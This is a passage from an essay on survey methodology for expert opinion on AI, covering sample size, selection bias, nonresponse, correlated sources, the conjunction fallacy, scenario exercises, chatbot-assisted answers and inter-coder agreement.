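| 251 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 92 | 98 |

The last column is the most realistic, because people rarely write down everything they think, especially when one text box serves several questions. If 5% of respondents hold a view and 30% of those mention it, only 1.5% of respondents will raise it, and the chance that at least one of 67 respondents does so falls from 97% to 64%. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which is one reason 17 interviews may turn up more views than 17 essays.

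The same formula shows that a view can be fairly common among experts even if none of 67 randomly chosen experts mentions it. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>67</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* = 4.4%, so if everyone who holds a view mentions it, a view held by 4.4% of experts would still be missing from one such survey in 20. If only 30% of those who hold it write it down, the same is true of a view held by about 15% of experts. So the absence of an argument from 67 responses doesn't show that experts reject it or have never heard of it.

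The formula also holds only if respondents' views are independent. Caviola and Saad asked people to suggest further names, and colleagues who read the same papers will tend to raise the same points. If the 67 respondents were equivalent to only 30 independent ones, the chance of hearing a view held by 5% of experts would be 79%.

Selection affects whether a survey finds a view less than it affects the percentage of respondents who hold it. If 5% of experts hold a view and they are half as likely as others to answer, about 2.6% of respondents will hold it, an error of almost half. But the chance that at least one of 67 respondents holds it falls only from 97% to 82%. Selection is a more serious problem when a whole school of thought is absent, as MIRI's staff were from McLean's interviews.

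### Saturation

Researchers who analyse interviews and open answers use the term saturation for the point where further answers add no new considerations. Advice on when to expect it varies widely. In *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, Fugard and Potts (2015) found recommended sample sizes ranging from about two people to over 400, and offered a calculator instead. It uses much the same reasoning as the formula above, but lets researchers require more than one mention of a theme. This is sensible because a single mention might be a writing mistake or a misreading by the coder. If 10% of people would mention a theme, researchers need 29 participants for an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice, compared with 16 for hearing it at least once.

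Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey*, estimated how often additional respondents raise new themes. They repeatedly drew people at random from an earlier study of the burden that medical treatment places on patients. After 30 people, the next person had a 32% chance of adding at least one new theme. The chance fell to 24% after 50 people and 12% after 100. A random sample of 150 people supplied 92% of the themes in the full study.

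If experts on digital minds are as varied as patients describing their treatment, a 68th respondent would have had about a one-in-five chance of adding a theme. However, Tran and colleagues could draw only on people who had already answered, so their 92% is a share of what respondents said and leaves out themes that only non-respondents would have raised. They also found that 85% of 100 published surveys with open questions had used convenience samples (whoever was easy to reach), with a median of 167 people. The surveys of AI experts are fairly ordinary in this respect.

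Interview studies can use far fewer people when they need only the main themes. Hennink and Kaiser's systematic review, *Sample Sizes for Saturation in Qualitative Research* (2022), found that they typically reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, mostly with fairly uniform groups and narrow questions. Seventeen people give a 95% chance of hearing any given theme that at least 16% of the group would raise, but a researcher looking for the one former hospital buyer who knows about restrictive contracts would need more.

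Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object to this approach. They describe Fugard and Potts's calculator as "steeped in a quantitative logic" that doesn't suit exploratory research, and fear that funders and journal editors will use it to judge studies. In their view, researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them already in the data, so a theme has no fixed prevalence to put into a formula.

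The objection is strong for broad themes, such as the ones Elon's editors used to sort essays, because a researcher who uses broad headings reaches saturation sooner than one who uses narrow ones. It is weaker for specific claims, because different readers would mostly agree on whether a respondent mentioned, for example, that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years before awarding a prize. The formula is safest as a guide to how many people might raise a specific point, and shouldn't be used as proof that a survey is complete.

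Organisers can also use the answers they collect to estimate how much they have missed. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out that the chance of the next mention being something new is roughly the number of considerations mentioned exactly once, divided by the total number of mentions. If 67 people make 400 mentions in total, and 60 considerations are mentioned only once, the chance is about 60/400, or 15%. Readers can't do this for Caviola and Saad's lists, which rarely give counts.

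### How a slight difference in willingness to answer distorts a large survey

Elections are the best place to study selection, because the count eventually reveals the right answer. In 2018 the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula that splits a survey's error into three parts:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

- The error, or bias, is the survey's average minus the true average. For a yes-or-no view, these averages are simply the percentages who hold it.
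- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and holding the view. It is zero if holders and non-holders answer at the same rate, and positive if holders are more likely to answer.
- *f* is the fraction of the population that answered.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the view in the population, a measure of how divided people are. For a yes-or-no view that a share *P* holds, it is √(*P*(1 − *P*)), which is never more than 0.5.

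*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that ρ, the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer, is zero on average in a truly random sample, so the sample differs from the population only by chance. When people choose whether to respond, ρ can average something other than zero, and even a small correlation is enough to distort the results.

The UCL survey's analysis included 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, so *f* is 0.043 and √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 4.73. If half of the invited researchers hold some view, σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 4.73 × 0.5 = 0.118, and the survey result would be 62% instead of 50%.

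A correlation of 0.05 between holding a view and answering the survey means that about 5.3% of the people who hold the view answered, compared with 3.3% of those who don't. That difference would be easy to miss, but with it, 2,634 of the 4,260 respondents would hold the view.

By Meng's formula, a random sample with the same typical error would have at most about *f*/((1 − *f*)ρ²) people, which in this case is 0.0447/0.0025, or 18. An organiser would learn as much about the percentage from 18 randomly chosen researchers, if they all answered, as from 4,260 volunteers. The volunteers' answers would also be more misleading, because the usual margin of error for 4,260 people is 1.5 points, which gives a range of 60% to 63% that excludes the true answer. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for this tendency of larger datasets to make people more confident in a wrong answer.

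The real value of ρ for the UCL survey is unknown, but the assumed value of 0.05 is not unreasonable. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied Meng's formula to a survey of 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. The survey's 4,222 respondents in Texas predicted Donald Trump's share of the vote there about as well as 19 random voters would have. Across the states, the average correlation between answering and voting for Trump was −0.0044. The correlation shrinks when a smaller fraction of people answer, and the survey had only about one respondent for every 2,700 votes cast in Texas. If Texans with and without some view had answered in the same ratio as in the UCL example (5.3 to 3.3), the correlation would have been about 0.0046, close in size to the average across the states.

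The comparison makes the election survey look a little worse than it was, because Chooi used its answers before the final weighting and included people who didn't vote. After an adjustment for turnout, the average correlation was −0.0030. AI researchers may also have less reason to avoid a university's questionnaire than Trump's voters had to avoid a pollster.

Extra respondents added almost no information. Wyoming's 88 respondents were as informative as a random sample of 17 voters, and the 4,222 in Texas were only slightly more informative. Across all the states, the equivalent random sample was between 12 and 22 people. *Six Statistical Senses* estimates that 2.3 million self-selected responses about the 2016 election were about as informative as 400 random ones.

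### What readers can do without the true answer

Chooi could calculate ρ only because officials had counted the votes. No such count exists of AI researchers' beliefs about extinction, so nobody can calculate the error in a survey of them. When a survey has no sampling frame, as with the digital minds survey, *f* is also unknown, so readers can't calculate how much error a given correlation would cause.

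Readers can still calculate how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a result. The odds of a view in the sample equal its odds in the population multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' response rates. In the UCL survey, 3.4% of answers named existential risk, which makes the odds 0.035. For the true share to be 20%, with odds of 0.25, people with this worry would have had to be about one-seventh as likely to answer as everyone else, which is hard to believe. The finding that few AI researchers name existential risk first may have other problems, but it is fairly safe from selection, even though the true figure might well be 2% or 6%.

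In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If people with this view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share among everyone invited would be about 31%. The 47% figure is therefore unreliable, but the survey still supports the claim that the view is common.

A survey with a steady bias can also measure change. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics who used Meng's framework against large surveys on COVID-19 vaccination, points out that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. If the same kinds of people answer each year, much of the error cancels out when one result is subtracted from the next. AI Impacts' date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and that shift is probably more trustworthy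 than either date. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

*Big data, big problems* also warns that Meng's framework leaves out non-sampling errors. These errors are large in surveys about the future of AI. Perfect sampling would not have removed the 17-year gap between answers to the two formats of AI Impacts' question about high-level machine intelligence.

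### Checking on the people who didn't answer

The most direct way to check whether non-respondents hold different views is to go back to some of them and press them to answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, after surveying four groups in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs. They worried that people who found the idea far-fetched would ignore the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research, had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

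Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the most cited AI authors. Three answered. The two highly cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the respondents in their group had, giving it an even chance of arriving by about 2025 on average. The conference participant's date was later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for their worry about selection bias, but admitted that the sample was very small.

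The result gives almost no reassurance that the survey didn't miss sceptics. Even if half of all non-respondents were firm sceptics, a random three would include none one time in eight. These three weren't a random sample either, since they agreed to answer and 25 others didn't. Dreyfus, the only non-respondent whose opinion is on record, held the view that Müller and Bostrom feared they were missing. They printed Dreyfus's reason, that people who talk of imminent superintelligence ignore the failure of past AI research, but the medians include no answer from Dreyfus.

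Grace and colleagues used public information instead. They took random samples of 369 people who had responded to the AI Impacts survey and 589 who hadn't, and looked up their gender, region, citations, employer and the year they began a PhD. Some groups were clearly less likely to respond. People in industry responded at 61% of the average rate for invitees, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%.

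These gaps matter only if the groups held different opinions, and mostly they didn't. Respondents in industry and those in academia both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Opinions differed more by region. People whose first degree was from Asia gave a median of 10% and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did. If more of them had answered, the survey would have shown slightly more worry and slightly earlier dates.

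Two researchers with the same employer, region and citation count can disagree completely about AI, and that difference may be why one of them answers the survey. Grace and colleagues argue that enthusiasts can't have dominated their survey, because only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That is reasonable, but the figure leaves out everyone who chose the next option, "a lot". Together, the two options account for 1,113 people, about 40% of all respondents.

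Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. The median of any mixture of the two groups must lie between 5% and 9%, so having too many respondents from the first group could not by itself explain the survey's median of 5%. One table in the paper suggests a much wider gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That can't be right, because the next table gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question.

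AI Impacts also ran a small experiment before its main survey, offering $50 to a random 5% of the people on its list and nothing to another random 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team decided to pay everyone. Money should attract people who don't care about the topic, which makes a sample more varied. Such an experiment can also reveal selection. The two groups start out alike, so if their answers differ, the difference must come from chance or from who was willing to reply. Chooi cites work by Michael Bailey that uses randomised devices to estimate ρ in an opinion poll without waiting for an election.

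An easier method is to compare early answers with late ones, assuming that people who reply only after the third email resemble those who never reply. If a view is held by 60% of people who answered the first email, 52% of those who needed one reminder and 45% of those who needed two, the share among people who never answered is probably below 45%. AI Impacts, UCL, and Müller and Bostrom all sent reminders, so they were able to try this. The assumption works for busy people but not for those who, like Dreyfus, refuse on principle.

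Weighting, which Murphy and colleagues used for LEAP, could also correct for industry's low response rate. AI Impacts could have counted each industry respondent about 1.6 times (1/0.61). This would have changed the median for extinction little, if at all, because industry and academia agreed. Weighting can correct only for characteristics the organisers know about. The American election survey matched its respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but its unweighted answers were still off by 13 percentage points on Trump's share of the vote in a typical state.

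Chooi cut that error to 5 points by assuming that selection in 2024 worked as it had in 2016. This method requires an earlier survey whose true answer later became known, and surveys of opinion about AI have none. Dominitz and Manski instead assume nothing about people who don't answer. Chooi cites their calculation that a poll with a reported error of about 3% has a real uncertainty of about 49%.

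The last method, which Müller and Bostrom also used, is to report each community separately. The table shows each group's median estimate of the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do most human jobs, and its mean probability that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Answered | Even chance by | Extremely bad (%) |
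|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 18 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 24 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 2050 | 6 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 8 |
| All | about 549 | 170 | 2040 | 18 |

The people at the conferences on general intelligence were the most worried and by far the most willing to answer. They made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower the 18% in the bottom row to about 12%. The organisers had also run or hosted the conferences from which two of the groups came. As with the digital minds survey, the separate rows are more informative than any overall figure. They show, for instance, that the two more technical groups thought an existential catastrophe much less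 likely than the other two did.

Splitting the results by group also shows differences that an average would hide. When asked which research might lead to such machines, 46% of the general intelligence group chose whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain in software, but none of the most cited authors did.

### Two small surveys that admit their limits

Field emailed 1,090 people a survey on their familiarity with AI safety and received 111 responses. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, and sceptics less likely. Field also notes that only 87 respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire, and that the 10% response rate is an estimate because it can't account exactly for people who heard of the survey by other means.

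Field also splits the results by profession. Asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A larger share of safety researchers would therefore have lowered the overall average of 3.13. Splitting the sample stops one profession from distorting the figures for another, but it doesn't correct for who answered within each profession, so Field's suggestion that it may reduce selection bias is too generous.

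The table of averages doesn't list the number of people in each group, but all nine averages for safety researchers are rounded sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they almost certainly come from seven people. The abstract is also worded less carefully than the limitations section. It reports that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", but 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well.

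Self-selection is less of a problem for one part of Field's survey. The software randomly assigned each respondent one of four articles, and respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading it. Random assignment made the four groups comparable with one another, though volunteers may differ from other experts. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. With about 22 people reading each article, the survey could have detected only a large effect.

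O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had a worse problem with small numbers in *Expert Survey*, because they wanted to rank 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 answered. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, scoring each from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy. That produced 546 assessments, or about five for each area. They then multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score for "promise".

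Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as AI models grow came first, with an average importance rating of 5.00 and a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Only three people had rated its importance. If a fourth had given it a neutral 3, the average would have dropped to 4.5 and the score to 19.1, putting it in joint fourth place. Areas with few ratings tend to end up at the top and bottom of rankings like this, because three people are much more likely than 16 to all give the same extreme score. The area with the most ratings, detecting hidden abilities in AI models, had 16 for each question and came sixth, and one more neutral rating would hardly have changed its score.

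Readers can make this calculation because O'Brien and colleagues print the number of ratings beside every average. They also left 29 areas with too few ratings out of the ranking, listed them in an appendix, and told readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. They could have applied the same caution to their finding that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area highly on both questions, which they call a strong signal for funders. They recruited mainly by inviting people who had written notable papers in each area and asked them to rate the areas they knew best, and most researchers think their own field is important and could use more money.

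The survey did better at collecting ideas. After a first look at the answers, O'Brien and colleagues wrote to 45 more experts in the areas with the fewest responses, which is a good way to fill gaps in coverage. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the list of 105, although the organisers had consulted the literature and about 15 specialists when drawing it up.

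## How to weigh detailed expert answers against the published literature

O'Brien and colleagues' respondents thought of research directions that a reading of the literature had missed, while Caviola and Saad's respondents barely addressed several published arguments. Readers need a way to compare expert answers with publications, because they will miss something if they rely on only one.

### What each source is good for

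The best reason to ask experts directly is that publications give a poor picture of what a field believes. In 17 interviews with AI safety specialists, McLean heard many standard views but also more opposition to them than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think. For example, seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Counting the articles on each side wouldn't show how many specialists agreed with it, because one enthusiast may write ten articles and people who find an argument weak often write nothing about it.

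Experts can also react to events faster than authors can publish. Sarma and colleagues note that the annual *International AI Safety Report* needed two extra updates in late 2025 because AI had advanced too quickly for its schedule.

The best reason to read the literature is that its authors have had to work their arguments out. One of McLean's interviewees, Daniel Filan, thought that even if Google could hire an unlimited number of graduates, it couldn't automate itself, because it would soon run out of people to supervise them. He thought AI systems as good as graduates would have the same problem. This is a useful point, but anyone writing it up as a paper would have to explain why some graduates couldn't supervise others and give an estimate, which critics could dispute, of how much supervision a graduate needs.

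Another interviewee, Richard Ngo, argued, as he also had in a blog post, that AI was very good at short tasks and got worse as tasks grew longer. In 2025, METR published measurements of the same pattern. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of task AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ngo's remark in the interview suggested what to measure, and METR's paper gave other researchers a method to criticise and a trend to check.

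The published literature also includes work by experts whom a survey's organizers did not think to invite. A survey about AI and jobs may have no economic historians among its respondents, but a reader can still find studies of how slowly electricity raised productivity in American factories.

Publication also has selection effects. Employees of AI companies may need permission to publish, editors prefer new claims to repeated doubts, and people who think a question silly rarely write papers about it. Much of the literature on AI forecasting has not been published in a journal. Sarma and colleagues found it mostly on blogs, discussion forums and the websites of research organisations. Some of the people who write these posts also answer the surveys, so the two sources are not fully independent.

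For most purposes, expert answers are a better guide than the literature to what specialists believe and which arguments persuade them, but the literature is better for checking whether those arguments are sound. Arguments that appear only in a survey are worth investigating before anyone relies on them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If ten experts give the same reason for a forecast, it matters whether they reached it separately or all read it in the same paper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin. Suppose two experts think an event has a 50% chance of happening, and each raises this to two-thirds after seeing a certain coin land heads. The right combined forecast is still two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but 80% if they saw different flips, because each head doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1 and then to 4:1. Someone who sees only the two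 forecasts can't tell which answer is right.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives a formula for a simple case. If *m* experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, together they are worth *m*/(1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent experts. The formula is exact only if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair is equally correlated, but it gives a rough idea of how much correlation matters.

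| Number of experts | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 67 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

A group of experts, however large, gives no more information than 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0.2, ten experts give as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and another 990 add the equivalent of 1.4 more. Nobody knows the correlation for experts on AI, but they read many of the same papers and follow the same news.

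Experts' reliance on the same paper matters only when a reader wants to know whether they are right. If ten experts repeat a claim from a paper they have all read, a survey of opinion should still count all ten, because each of them believes it. Their agreement is also slightly stronger evidence than the paper alone, because ten careful readers are more likely than one to notice a mistake in it.

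Similar wording is a poor guide to whether answers share a source, so two essays can look quite different and still rest on the same evidence. Bara tested this by having a language model read short invented memos about a company, estimate its revenue and explain the estimate. Software then grouped the explanations by similarity. Changing how the explanations were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of separate sources behind them changed it by only 0.04.

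Asking respondents for their reasons and sources is more reliable. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that when people share the reasons behind their forecasts, others can identify the information those forecasts have in common and avoid counting it twice. For example, readers of LEAP's rationales on the Millennium Prize problems can see how much of the support for high forecasts came from one remark by Demis Hassabis.

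Srinivasan and colleagues also propose a way to pay for this. Experts report in turn to a supervisor, and each earns money according to how much their report improves the supervisor's forecast. The supervisor has promised to ignore any report without reasons. An expert who repeats what the supervisor already knows earns little. The proof assumes ideally rational participants, though, and real experts may be worse at spotting what they have in common.

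McLean took a simpler approach and asked interviewees for their own "inside view" rather than the opinions of people they trusted. This probably reduced deference, but it can't remove the influence of having read the same work. Some interviewees said that too little independent thought was one of the field's mistakes.

### Arguments that nobody mentions

As in the digital minds survey, silence about a published argument may not mean rejection, and how a reader counts it can greatly change a result. Of McLean's 17 interviewees, seven accepted, at least to some degree, the idea that AI with the wrong goals might take over, two explicitly disagreed, and eight did neither. So the share who accepted it is 41% of everyone interviewed, or 78% of those who took a clear position. The interviews can't show which figure is closer to the views of all 17.

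A rough calculation shows how little we can infer when one expert doesn't mention an argument. Suppose half of all experts accept the argument, and 40% of those who accept it would mention it in an essay, compared with 20% of those who reject it. Of 100 experts, 70 would not mention it, and 30 of those 70 would accept it. An expert who doesn't mention the argument therefore still has a 43% chance of accepting it, only slightly below the original 50%.

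The published literature also needs to be read with caution. An argument may have no published reply because it is strong, or because the people who could refute it are busy with something else. The eight or so paragraphs that a sceptic writes for a survey may be the only reply anyone has written.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Essays often describe the future as a chain of events. Each added detail tends to make the story more convincing, even though it makes the whole story less probable by adding one more thing that has to happen.

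Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. Linda was outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and argued that people were judging how well each description fitted Linda instead of how likely it was to be true.

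Expertise did little to prevent errors in judging probability. When 103 practising physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, an average of 91% put a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone, although the combination cannot be more likely.

Professional forecasters had a similar problem. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

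A more charitable explanation of the forecasters' result is that those who estimated the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland. Hearing about a plausible cause is a good reason to raise an estimate. This explanation doesn't apply to the students who compared the two statements about Linda side by side. But a detailed essay can give a reader good reason to think an outcome more likely by describing a way it could happen. The reader should then raise the probability of the outcome itself, and keep it at least as high as the probability of the outcome happening that way.

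Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce the error, so their percentages don't show how common it is in ordinary reasoning. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 people and found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, so the strength of the effect seems to depend on the story.

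A good way to check a prediction made up of several steps is to multiply the probabilities of the steps. Suppose an essayist predicts that hospitals will hand diagnosis over to AI, insurers will then stop paying for a doctor's second opinion, young doctors will leave the profession, medical schools will shrink, and by 2040 there will be too few doctors to check the machines. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It is then about twice as likely to be wrong as right, which may surprise a reader who finds every step likely.

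The 33% applies only to this exact chain of events. A shortage of doctors in 2040 could have other causes, such as a pay dispute, so its probability could be well above 33%. Soares argues that multiplying many steps, as Carlsmith's report does, makes a danger look too unlikely, partly because it leaves out such alternative causes. The best protection against both errors is to ask for the probability of the outcome as well as the probability of each step, and check whether the answers are consistent.

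Small changes to a question can also reduce errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible. Asking first for the percentage over 55 reduced the error rate to 31%, asking for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage reduced it to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%. But Chandrashekar and colleagues still found the error in the Linda problem when they asked for numbers of people.

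Paying for correct answers helps less. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) combined experiments with 3,276 participants and found that payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4. That would raise a 15% rate of correct answers to about 20%. Larger payments worked no better than small ones.

### Threshold 2030 and stories that begin with "if"

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but misleading as the main tool for judging how probable it is. The Threshold 2030 conference, held in Boston in October 2024, used them for the purpose they are good at. The research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus brought together 30 economists, AI policy specialists and forecasters for two days. They asked participants to write about the economic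 consequences of three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- AI systems are better versions of those of 2024, and still mostly wait for people to tell them what to do.
- AI outperforms people on 95% of well-defined tasks, but still needs oversight and is worse at combining tasks and dealing with people.
- AI outperforms people at all mental work, and can replace them in nearly every job.

For these exercises, participants set aside their own expectations about AI's progress. They wrote more than 100 pages, in which the effects on employment ranged from modest job losses in the first scenario to 40% unemployment in the third.

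The 40% figure is for unemployment if the third scenario happens. It doesn't measure how likely that scenario is, so it isn't a forecast for 2030. Two readers could agree with everything the participants wrote and still expect different unemployment rates, because they give the scenarios different probabilities. Suppose unemployment would be 5% in the first scenario, 10% in the second and 40% in the third. (Only the last figure comes from the conference.) A reader who gives the scenarios probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2% should expect average unemployment of 6.6%. A reader who gives them 50%, 30% and 20% should expect 13.5%.

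The participants also made forecasts for 2030 without assuming any scenario, and these were much less dramatic. They expected 6% more physicians, 9% fewer programmers, and no great change in workers' share of the world's income. Yet for the third scenario they had described AI almost completely replacing people in mental work. These answers are consistent if the participants thought the third scenario very unlikely by 2030. Alternatively, they may have relied on familiar trends when asked for a number. Only a probability for each scenario would show which explanation is right. Karger and colleagues asked economists for such probabilities in their later study of the American economy.

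The essays are still useful for the considerations they raise. Participants argued, for instance, that slow-moving institutions and a lack of infrastructure would hold back the use of even very capable AI. A reader can check that claim without knowing how soon such AI will arrive. But anyone who quotes a predicted consequence should include the scenario it assumes.

### Answers written by chatbots

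Long-form surveys depend on people writing down what they think, but a growing number of respondents use language models to help write their answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on Prolific, a website that pays its members to answer surveys. They found that 34% had used language models to help them answer open-ended questions.

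*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that roughly a quarter of the study's 800 or so participants sometimes used chatbots, and fewer than 10% used them very often. The most common reason was to get help expressing their thoughts, and many users turned to a chatbot when they found the instructions unclear. The researchers promised that admitting chatbot use would not affect anyone's chances of taking part in future studies, but some people may still not have admitted it.

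To see how chatbot use changes survey answers, Zhang and colleagues compared language models' answers with people's answers from three studies done before the release of ChatGPT, when respondents were very unlikely to have used a chatbot. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. People wrote in more concrete and emotional language, and were more likely to describe Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans in dehumanising terms. A chatbot would have removed much of this language, which a researcher studying prejudice would want to see. In these simulations the models wrote the whole answer, so the effect is probably smaller when people use a chatbot only to tidy up their own text.

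Experts writing under their own names may be no less likely to use chatbots than people who answer surveys for money. In Elon's 2025–26 survey, 26% of the essay writers who answered the question said they had used a language model at least somewhat. Experts may even be the heavier users, because the Prolific figure covers anyone who had ever used one for an open question, while Elon's covers a single essay. But Elon asked more than a year later, when the models were better and more people were used to them.

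Chatbot-written answers distort the count of common arguments much more than they reduce the chance of hearing rare ones. Suppose 10% of experts would mention job losses unprompted, but a chatbot always mentions them. If 7% of respondents submit whatever the chatbot writes, the share of essays mentioning job losses rises to about 16%. If 26% do, it rises to 33%. Now suppose 5% of experts hold a rare view and would all write it down. Losing 26% of 67 respondents would lower the chance of hearing that view only from 97% to about 92%.

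Chatbots also make respondents less independent of each other. Bara had one language model read the same document repeatedly and found a correlation of 0.72 between the errors in its answers. If ten respondents ask the same chatbot to summarise a paper, they may well all repeat the same misreading.

The literature may not solve this, because authors use the same tools. Sarma and colleagues had language models from three companies draft most of their report. Human researchers directed and checked the work, and found wrong publication dates, papers that didn't exist and claims that went further than the evidence. They corrected these errors and saw no sign that they favoured one conclusion, but remained alert to blind spots that the models might share. If experts and authors both rely on a few models, agreement between a survey and the literature is weaker evidence that either is right.

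Some researchers deliberately use language models to simulate respondents. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that such simulations should include free text, partly because open answers can reveal views the researcher didn't expect. This is a better reason to ask open questions of people than of language models, because Zhang and colleagues found the models' answers to be so similar.

According to Zulkey, organisers can reduce AI use by asking people not to use it, and clear, short questions remove one of the reasons for it. Some survey software can also block pasted text or accept voice recordings. Blocking pasted text would annoy experts, who often draft long answers elsewhere, but a five-minute recording might suit them. A complete ban on AI also has a drawback, because someone with an original idea and limited English may need help to express it. Janet Xu, who co-wrote the study, is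 more worried about people who ask a chatbot what to think. Organisers could allow AI help with language, ask respondents how they used it, and print their replies beside the essays.

### Checking a claim step by step

An invented example shows how organisers can deal with most of these problems. Suppose a survey organiser reports that "experts agree" AI tutors will widen the gap between rich and poor pupils by 2035. Sixty people wrote essays, and the organiser counted 42 as predicting a wider gap. The report prints one essay in full. Its author expects rich schools to buy the best tutoring systems and pay staff to supervise pupils, while poor schools use free systems without supervision. Pupils at the poor schools would then stop logging on, and the gap in exam results would grow.

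The organiser should compare the essays with a literature review, ideally listing the published arguments before inviting anyone, so that the essays don't influence the list. The organiser then records which arguments each essay accepts, rejects or leaves out. For example, the review might contain five arguments that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor pupils and three that it won't. The comparison might show that 31 essays argue that poor schools can't afford good systems, but none mentions the published argument that cheap AI tutors will most help pupils whose parents can't pay for a human tutor. It might also show that two essays make a point missing from the review, that rich parents may pay extra to keep human teachers.

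**Two people should code the essays blind**, without seeing the respondents' names or each other's decisions. Suppose that, out of 60 essays, the first coder finds 42 that predict a wider gap and the second finds 36, with 34 in common. They also agree that 16 essays don't predict it, so they agree on 50 of the 60, or 83%. Two people who sorted the essays at random in these proportions would agree 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.83 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the ten disputed essays say that the gap "could" widen, which the first coder counted as a prediction and the second did not.

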